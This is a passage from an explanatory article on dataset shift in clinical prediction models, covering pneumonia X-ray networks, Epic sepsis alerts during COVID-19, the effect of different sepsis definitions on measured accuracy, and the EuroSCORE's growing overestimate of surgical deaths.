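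van Amsterdam acknowledges that treating all diagnosis as prediction from effects may be too crude, because diagnostic models often include causes such as age. The pneumonia network shows another way that this can fail. White areas in the lungs are an effect of pneumonia, but a metal token is not. The hospital determines both the style of the token and, through the patients it admits, the pneumonia rate. That makes the hospital a third factor behind both, like smoking in the case of yellow fingers and lung cancer.

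### Mild and severe disease

The label-shift assumption could fail even for a network that used only the lung regions of the image, because pneumonia is easier to see in some patients than in others. Suppose a network detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 70% at a hospital where half the cases are severe, but 54% at one where only a tenth are. P(X|Y=1) differs between the two hospitals because their pneumonia cases differ in severity.

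Doctors call this a spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein and illustrate it with simulations. Two simulated populations each had a disease prevalence of 20%. Where many people were close to the diagnostic threshold, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Where the healthy and the sick formed more distinct groups, the figures were 98% and 99%. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence.

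Correcting for prevalence does not solve this. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection with a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, measured by comparing infected patients at a hospital clinic with orthopaedic patients. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would calculate from these figures that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. But among these patients, sensitivity is 72% and specificity 92%, so the chance is 50%. The calculation is wrong, even with the right prevalence, because P(X|Y) differs between the study patients and the doctor's patients. Guarantees that assume label shift have the same weakness because they require P(X|Y) to stay the same.

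The spectrum of patients without the disease matters too, and the label-shift assumption looks badly wrong for the pneumonia data. At Mount Sinai, 59.7% of X-rays had the consolidation label and 34.2% had the pneumonia label. Even if every X-ray with pneumonia also showed consolidation, at least 38% of those without pneumonia must have shown it. At NIH, the figure is at most about 4%. A network that relies on consolidation would therefore be much worse at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without it at Mount Sinai than at NIH.

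Some of that difference may come from the labels. Mount Sinai's software counted a finding as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at NIH or Indiana. That would be an outcome-definition shift. Labelling software also makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show a report from the Boston collection in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled it as pneumonia. The patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

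The published data are not enough to determine how much of the drop in performance between Mount Sinai and NIH came from differences in the patients, the machines or the labels. Having the same radiologists label a sample of X-rays from both hospitals using the same criteria would at least isolate the effect of the labels.

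## Sepsis alerts during the first months of COVID-19

Zech and colleagues had a diagnosis for every X-ray, so they could count their networks' mistakes. The problems a sepsis model had early in the COVID-19 pandemic are harder to classify, because the published figures show how often it raised an alert but not how often it was right.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage from the body's response to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of developing it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

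### Alerts at 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had increased. They counted alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, using scores the model produced between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. The alert threshold was a score of 6, and each patient could trigger at most one alert a day.

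| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. In the study's main comparison, the share rose from 9% in the third week before the first case to 21% in the third week after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Two weeks later, alerts were 58% above the earlier level. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals, while results at the smaller ones varied more.

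### Two explanations

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues called the Michigan alerts "spurious". They attributed the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which they said had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A change in that relationship would be concept shift, but the letter gives no figures for demographics, fever or sepsis.

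Wong and colleagues, writing four months later, say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of alerts. If that is the whole explanation, the hospitals had more patients with worrying features, which is covariate shift.

The two groups are not really opponents, since Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, co-wrote both papers. He also gave both explanations in a University of Michigan news article about the research, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

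Alert counts support only part of the letter's argument. A fixed model calculates its score from the recorded features alone, so if P(Y|X) had changed and P(X) had not, the distribution of scores and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The rise in alerts therefore shows that P(X) changed, but it is compatible with any change in P(Y|X), or none. Even if the letter is right about fever and bacterial sepsis, that alone would not explain the extra alerts.

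Pure label shift is unlikely. As with the mammography upgrade, it could raise the share of patients with alerts by 11 percentage points only if the share with sepsis rose by at least 11 points, which would be an enormous increase in bacterial sepsis. Sepsis from a new virus could have become that common, but label shift also requires sepsis to produce the same features as before, and viral sepsis probably would not.

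### How much cancelled surgery can explain

The weekly figures allow a rough test of whether cancelled surgery explains the rise. Suppose that none of the 3,525 patients missing from the wards by the third week would have triggered an alert. The same 953 alerts would then have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14.4%, but the actual share was 20.5%. Removing low-risk patients can therefore explain at most about 5 of the 11 points, and none of the 410 additional alerts a day, since having fewer patients does not add alerts.

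The additional alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the kinds of patients who were there before. The timing suggests new patients. In the first two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by 13%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by 5%, but alerts rose by 44%. Wards seem to have emptied and then filled with people who had COVID-19, many of whom were very ill. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care.

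Closer monitoring, a change in recording rather than in the patients, may also have contributed. If nurses measured vital signs more often in patients with COVID-19, those patients' scores had more chances to cross the threshold.

There is strong evidence that P(X) changed, probably mainly because patients were sicker, but a change in P(X) alone is not enough to establish covariate shift.

### An infection missing from the model

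There is a good reason to doubt that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Epic developed the model before the pandemic, so COVID-19 status was not among its features. As with the unrecorded type of infection in the earlier fever example, the risk for a patient with fever is then an average over patients with and without COVID-19:

P(sepsis | fever) = P(sepsis | fever, COVID) × P(COVID | fever) + P(sepsis | fever, no COVID) × P(no COVID | fever)

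Suppose 20% of patients with fever but no COVID-19 have bacterial sepsis, compared with 4% of those with fever and COVID-19. Before the pandemic, the risk of sepsis among patients with fever is 20%. Once half of the patients with fever have COVID-19, the risk is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12%. The risk within each group stays the same, but P(Y|X) changes in the recorded data.

The 4% is close to the rates hospitals found. *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients* (Nori, Cowman and colleagues, 2020) reports such infections in 152 of 4,267 patients (3.6%) admitted in New York between 1 March and 18 April 2020. The *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health emergencies* estimates that 3.1% to 5.5% of COVID-19 patients had a bacterial infection when they arrived. These figures make the letter's explanation plausible, but they cover COVID-19 patients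 in general rather than those whose features would have triggered an alert. They also don't show how often patients with the same features had bacterial sepsis in 2019.

The direction of the change also depends on what counts as sepsis. If a hospital includes organ damage caused by the virus itself, and 30% of patients with fever and COVID-19 develop it, the risk of sepsis with fever rises from 20% to 25% instead of falling to 12%. The same alerts could then be too few rather than too many. A definition that treats antibiotics as a sign of infection would add more cases, because many patients received them as a precaution (56.5% of 1,705 COVID-19 patients in a study cited by the SHEA statement). The distinction may have mattered little to nurses. As Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert could have prompted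 the wrong response.

In theory, adding COVID-19 status to the features would have turned this concept shift into covariate shift. It would not have fixed the model, because the development data contained no patients with COVID-19, so the model could not have learned their risk.

### Comparing patients with the same features

To settle the question, researchers would need records from before and during the first wave that include each patient's features at the time of the score, whether the patient then developed sepsis, and whether the cause was bacterial, viral or both. They could then match 2020 patients to 2019 patients with the same features and compare sepsis rates, separately for the 2020 patients with and without COVID-19.

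| Sepsis rate in 2020, compared with 2019 patients who had the same features | Covariate shift only | COVID-19 status is the missing feature | Care or recording also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without COVID-19 | Same | Same | Probably different |
| Patients with COVID-19 | Same | Different | Probably different |

In practice, evaluators would have to match patients on the model's score rather than on every feature, which is a weaker test. The alerts also complicate the comparison, because if a doctor gives antibiotics early in response to one and the patient recovers, the record may count a correct alert as a false alarm.

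*Pediatric Emergency Department Sepsis Screening Tool Accuracy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* comes close to providing the data needed. It covers 59,335 visits to one emergency department before the pandemic and 51,990 during it, and it separates children with COVID-19 from those without. But it evaluates a simple rule rather than the Epic model, and it compares sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, all of which can change with the mix of patients even if P(Y|X) does not.

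The answer matters less now to hospitals that use the model, because Epic has updated it. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still found a high alert burden across four health systems.

### A cancer model with recorded deaths

Outcomes were available for a University of Pennsylvania model that estimates cancer outpatients' risk of death within 180 days. When the estimated risk is at least 10%, the clinic prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020.

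This time the share of appointments that the model rated as high-risk fell, from 34.7% before the pandemic to 28.2% between June and December 2020, while overall mortality was similar. Among patients who died, the model had flagged 58.8% at their first appointment in the pre-pandemic period (95% interval 55.8% to 61.9%) but only 42.3% at their first appointment in the later period (36.8% to 47.8%). With a randomly chosen appointment for each patient instead, the share fell from 71.5% to 59.8%.

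Parikh and colleagues attribute the decline to fewer laboratory tests and more telemedicine. The share of appointments with no laboratory test in the previous six months rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for these patients and 14.0% for the rest. As with the missing lactate tests discussed earlier, the risk associated with a missing result may have changed, because in 2020 the patient could also have been sick but stayed at home.

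The average predicted risk fell from 13.2% before the pandemic to 11.0% in the later period, and the published averages suggest that missing tests explain only roughly a third of this fall. If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, the later average would have been about 11.8%. Telemedicine explains little of the fall, because patients seen in person had an average predicted risk of only 11.2%. Patients who still had some tests, but fewer than usual, may account for more of it.

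The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), states more cautiously that fewer laboratory tests "may have contributed", and reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. If calibration held, alerts may have dropped partly because some patients' recorded features correctly indicated a lower risk. This alone can lower the share of deaths above a fixed threshold. Concept shift is still likely, but the evidence for it is weaker than the preprint suggests.

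Staff could notice a problem more easily with the Michigan model, and nurses there complained about the extra alerts within weeks. Doctors in Pennsylvania had no reason to notice that a prompt was missing.

### Other models with outcomes

The US Veterans Health Administration's risk model, which predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days, provides clearer evidence of a change in P(Y|X). *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that the share of high-risk patients who had the outcome fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020. The model was no worse at ranking patients, as measured by the share of all outcomes that occurred in the top tenth, which it labelled high-risk. That share was about 48% in both years. The overall outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which is enough to explain nearly the whole drop among high-risk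 patients.

The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so the recorded features did not indicate that outcomes would become rarer. The most likely explanation is that patients with the same features had a lower risk of being in hospital, perhaps because they avoided hospitals or because hospitals postponed their care. The researchers found marked changes in 19 features, but retraining the model without those features did not reduce the drift, as would be expected if the main change was in P(Y|X).

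Other models had mixed results. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019 to train models that predict death after surgery. Most performed worse on patients from the pandemic, including versions they had modified to resist drift.

By contrast, *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a stable AUROC of 0.78 between October 2021 and September 2022 for a tool that predicts blood culture results, although its developers had never trained it on patients with COVID-19. The steady Brier score of 0.10, which the study cites as evidence of good calibration, is weak evidence because 13.4% of cultures were positive, and predicting 13.4% for every culture would have scored 0.116. Only 328 cases that year involved COVID-19, and the first wave was long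 over, so we can infer little from the result about how the tool would have performed in April 2020.

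## Sepsis prediction under different definitions of sepsis

Outcome records help to classify a failure, but with sepsis someone must first decide which patients had it. No single test confirms the condition, so researchers apply a rule to each patient's record, such as requiring a billing code or some combination of blood cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ damage. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* applied five common rules to the same 286,759 hospital encounters, and the share classified as sepsis ranged from 4.4% to 11.3%. The two most modern rules identified 21,550 and 12,494 cases, but only 7,763 cases met both.

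A model's measured accuracy depends partly on how its evaluators define sepsis. The best-known test of the Epic Sepsis Model used a different definition from the developer's.

### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62–0.64), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

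| | Epic's development | Michigan validation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 405,000 encounters at three health organisations, 2013–2015 | 38,455 stays at one hospital, 2018–2019 |
| Who had sepsis | Patients whom the hospital billed for sepsis | Patients who met federal surveillance criteria, or who had a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours |
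| When sepsis began | When a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests | When the patient met the criteria |
| AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the difference on Epic's outcome label in an interview for Malcom's University of Michigan article, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis because hospitals bill differently. He also said Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He thought Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, not that it was wrong.

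If Singh is right, at least part of the drop came from outcome-definition shift. But the hospitals, patients and years also differed, and the Michigan researchers excluded stays in which the model could have raised a live alert, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the drop came from the definition.

An Epic spokesperson quoted by TechTarget objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a threshold that flags too many patients. The threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on any one threshold. The spokesperson also pointed to 183 patients whom the model flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers cite the same patients as evidence that the model added little, because those patients were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

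### Antibiotic orders and the time of onset

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a feature, which left it open to the kind of leakage described earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020. They assigned each stay the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, and varied that cutoff.

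| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, patients and sepsis criteria, but the AUROC ranges from good to no better than chance. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Most of the model's apparent performance came from scores it produced after clinicians had started to act.

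Antibiotic orders explain only part of the Epic model's fall in AUROC. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 with the same change, so more than half of that fall may have come from having less information early in a stay.

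These results complicate Singh's explanation. If Epic had dated sepsis from the first intervention and counted only earlier scores, its test would have resembled the one in the bottom row, which is the hardest. Epic's higher figures make more sense if some of the scores it counted came after treatment had begun, or if patients with billing codes were easier to identify.

### One model, three definitions

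*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, April 2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of the definition. The study evaluated version 2 of the Epic model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters. The model ran silently from March to August 2024 and produced a score every 15 minutes.

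The researchers compared the same model's scores with three definitions of sepsis. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. US hospitals use the second definition, SEP-1, to report their quality of care to Medicare. The third, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), is a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | ASE |
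|---|---|---|---|
| Onset taken from | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 5.8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
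| Precision at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision over all thresholds, and random scores give an area equal to the sepsis rate.

Changing the definition from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 raised the AUROC but lowered precision. The paper's abstract says that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision and calibration but not of the AUROC. The two measures disagree because precision depends on how common the outcome is:

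odds of sepsis if flagged = [sensitivity / false-positive rate] × odds of sepsis overall

The published figures imply that the ratio in brackets was about 6.0 for SEP-1, 4.3 for Sepsis-3 and 3.1 for ASE. The model therefore best separated patients with sepsis from those without it under SEP-1, but fewer than half as many patients had sepsis by that definition as by Sepsis-3. If SEP-1 cases had been as common as Sepsis-3 cases, the same ratio would have given a precision of about 15%.

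The calibration errors also seem to follow from the sepsis rates. Calibration error here is the average gap between the score, divided by 100, and the observed rate of sepsis. If the scores were too high throughout and averaged 8%, sepsis rates of 1.2%, 2.9% and 2.0% would give gaps of 6.8, 5.1 and 6.0 percentage points, which round to the three published errors. Even the smallest error, 5 points, is larger than the highest sepsis rate, 2.9%. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

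### What else changed with the definition

The three definitions also date the start of sepsis differently, which affects which scores count, because the researchers used each patient's highest score before onset. With a score every 15 minutes, a typical patient with sepsis would have about 23 scores before onset under SEP-1, 16 under Sepsis-3 and 7 under ASE. More scores give the model more chances to produce a high one, and the AUROC is higher under the definitions with later onset times.

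The AUROCs under SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 are closer, at 0.86 and 0.84, when each score is judged by whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, instead of using one score per patient. Timing may explain some of the original gap. A cleaner test would use every patient's score from the same time, such as one hour after arrival, and change only the definition used to decide who later had sepsis.

Version 2 seems to depend less than version 1 on what clinicians have already done. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other two definitions. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion of no significant degradation. The area under the precision–recall curve rose to 0.38 in that analysis,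 so the analysis may have covered a group in which sepsis was more common and patients with sepsis were harder to distinguish from those without it.

Timing is unlikely to be the whole story, because the definitions also picked out different patients.

| Type of encounter | Encounters | SEP-1 cases | Sepsis-3 cases | ASE cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, then home | 135,163 | 44 | 374 | 6 |
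| Emergency department, then admitted | 43,247 | 1,950 | 4,328 | 3,020 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 317 | 919 | 655 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 55 | 210 | 199 |

ASE requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so patients who went home almost never qualified. SEP-1 seems to have selected the sickest patients. Of those who met it, 21.9% died in hospital, compared with 18.7% for ASE. The paper gives 14.2% for Sepsis-3, but the count printed beside it corresponds to 8.9%. Very sick patients are probably easier to recognise, and SEP-1 dates onset from abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which the model also uses as inputs.

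Patients who went home made up 68% of encounters and could have made the model look better than it was, since few of them had sepsis and most were probably easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROCs were lower, at 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for ASE. The gap between the highest and lowest was wider than when patients who went home were included, so they did not cause it.

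### Why a new rule changes P(Y|X)

Outcome-definition shift can occur without any change in the patients or their features. Let x be the features that the model reads. Call the recorded outcome Y_A under the old rule and Y_B under the new one. Among patients with features x:

P(Y_B=1|x) = P(Y_A=1|x) − P(Y_A=1, Y_B=0|x) + P(Y_A=0, Y_B=1|x)

The second term on the right is the share of patients who lose the sepsis label under the new rule, and the third is the share who gain it. P(Y|X) stays the same only if these two shares are equal for every combination of features. Otherwise there is concept shift in the recorded data, even though nobody's health has changed. P(X) is identical under both rules, so importance weighting would give every patient a weight of 1 and change nothing.

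Correcting for prevalence does not solve the problem either, because it assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. Definitions of sepsis differ on criteria such as severity and length of treatment, which are related to the features, so a new definition usually changes the distribution of features among the cases.

The model in the earlier example reads only fever, and in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have fever. The original rule labels 100 patients as having sepsis. A stricter rule keeps only the 50 most severe cases, nearly all with fever. A third rule also labels 100 patients, but more of them lack fever than under the original rule.

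| | Original rule | Stricter rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with fever | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Cases without fever | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| Outcome rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Risk with fever | 30% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Risk without fever | 5% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Prediction with fever, after prevalence correction | 30% | 16.9% | 30% |
| Prediction without fever, after prevalence correction | 5% | 2.4% | 5% |
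| AUROC of the model | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Under the stricter rule, the correction lowers the predicted risk too much for patients with fever and too little for patients without it. The AUROC rises while the precision of flagging every patient with fever falls from 30% to 22.5%, as in the move from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1. Under the third rule, the outcome rate has not changed, so the correction does nothing, although both predictions are wrong. A hospital that monitored only its patients' features and the overall outcome rate would not notice this change.

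The Mass General Brigham figures show the same problem in real patients. A prevalence correction to convert Sepsis-3 risks into ASE risks would multiply every patient's odds by 0.66. The right factor is about 0.68 for patients admitted through the emergency department, so the correction would work quite well for them on average. The right factor is about 0.95 for patients admitted after an operation and about 0.02 for patients who went home, although nobody can be sure on arrival who will go home.

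The reliable fix is to relabel the development records using the new sepsis definition, then refit or recalibrate the model. Relabelling is easier than collecting new outcomes if the hospital has kept the culture times, antibiotic doses and laboratory results that the definition requires. Without relabelled records, a certificate proved for the old outcome does not automatically cover the new one.

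### One definition at four health systems

A sepsis model can perform better at some sites than at others even when they all define sepsis the same way. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, evaluated version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four used Sepsis-3, and each had tuned the model on its own past patients.

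| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

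The AUROC varied by 0.10 between the health systems, about as much as it varied between definitions at Mass General Brigham. The thresholds varied even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, probably far fewer.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the variation. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital may be easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. The Michigan and Oregon sites are referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the share of sepsis cases this excluded varied widely between sites. All of these reasons are plausible, but the four sites differ in too many ways to tell how much each one matters.

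Another possible reason is that the same definition can produce different labels at different hospitals. Under Sepsis-3, a patient with organ dysfunction counts as a case only if clinicians also order a culture and give antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital test and treat more readily than doctors at another, that hospital will record more sepsis among equally sick patients, so P(Y|X) will differ between the two.

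The model's own alerts could have a similar effect, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture that makes the patient a case. The researchers acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates after version 2 launched were consistent with earlier ones. This is somewhat reassuring, although all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

Studies calculate "Sepsis-3" in different ways. The four-system study dated onset from when a patient first met the criteria, while Dutta and colleagues dated it from the culture or antibiotics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured organ dysfunction with a simpler bedside score.

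Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions. When they tested at each hour of the stay whether the model could predict sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was only 0.62. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for the same definition and time horizon. Part of the difference may come from the hour-by-hour method, which compares patients at the same point in their stays, so the AUROC does not benefit from the fact that most sepsis begins early.

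### How much of the Michigan drop the definition explains

Results for version 1 elsewhere somewhat support Singh's explanation. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at another hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Another study, which used Sepsis-3, found 0.77. The definitions that gave higher AUROCs differed from those used at Michigan, as we would expect if the definition caused the drop.

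But differences between hospitals could have produced the same pattern. The four-system study also ran version 1 on its patients, and the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 under a single definition of sepsis. That spread is nearly as large as the gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's best figure.

Lyons and colleagues also found wide variation in a 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. This pattern depends heavily on two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and it is weak among the other seven. A higher sepsis rate would not lower the AUROC by itself, so those two hospitals must have differed in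 some other way, perhaps in how sick their patients were or how readily their doctors tested for infection.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these nine results with the two from Michigan. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% interval 0.61–0.70), and all 11 results were below Epic's range. This is good evidence that the Michigan result was not a fluke, but weaker evidence about what another hospital should expect, because 99.7% of the variation between results was not due to chance. The two Michigan studies also cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, and the analysis does not include the studies that found 0.77 and 0.83.

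The difference in definitions at Michigan is well documented, but how much of the drop in AUROC it explains is still unknown. Applying Epic's billing-code rule and onset times to the same 38,455 stays would measure this. If the AUROC rose from 0.63 to around 0.8, the definition would explain most of the drop. If it hardly changed, the cause would have to be the patients, the hospital's records or the model itself.

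## Surgical death rates that fell after the model was built

Hospitals have much less room to disagree about which patients died than about which had sepsis. The logistic EuroSCORE (European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. In England and Wales, it increasingly overestimated deaths over ten years, although the outcome's definition did not change.

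### Riskier patients, fewer deaths

EuroSCORE is a logistic regression on facts known before the operation, such as the patient's age, how well the heart pumps and how urgent the surgery is. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers used data on 13,302 patients, collected in eight European countries between September and December 1995. In *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations between April 2001 and March 2011. Their data covered every National Health Service hospital in England and Wales that does heart surgery, and some private hospitals.

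| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Observed deaths were about 75% of the predicted number at the start and 37% at the end. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed this change.

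If P(Y|X) had not changed, a group with higher scores should have had more deaths, because the model ranks patients well. Had deaths stayed at about 73% of the predicted number, the death rate would have risen to about 5.6%. The actual rate was half that. P(X) did change, but covariate shift alone would have raised the death rate. Since the rate fell, patients with the same recorded features must have become less likely to die, which is concept shift.

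Pure label shift doesn't explain the change either. If deaths had become rarer while the features of patients who died, and of those who survived, stayed the same, there would have been slightly fewer high scores and the average prediction would have fallen. Instead, it rose by two percentage points.

This reasoning depends on the model's score being a fair summary of the features, which is only roughly true. Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues found in 2006 that the model predicted a death rate of 5.7% among 9,995 patients when the actual rate was 3.3%, and that the size of the error differed between types of surgery. A move towards the operations with the largest errors could therefore have widened the gap without any change in risk.

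Results within age groups make that explanation less likely. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers UK operations from 2002 to 2016.

| Age | Predicted risk, first year | Predicted risk, last year | Deaths, first year | Deaths, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 7.9% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 80 and over | 14.2% | 15.0% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

Among patients aged 80 and over, the average predicted risk hardly changed, yet the death rate halved. A different mix of operations could still explain some of this, but it would have to lower the actual risk greatly while leaving the predicted risk nearly constant.

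### Better care and other explanations

Better treatment is a convincing explanation for both trends, although the registry figures do not measure how care changed. Better care lowers the risk for a given patient, and surgeons then accept patients they would once have turned away. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) repeats a suggestion from the EuroSCORE study that surgeons became more willing to operate as anaesthesia, surgery and postoperative care improved.

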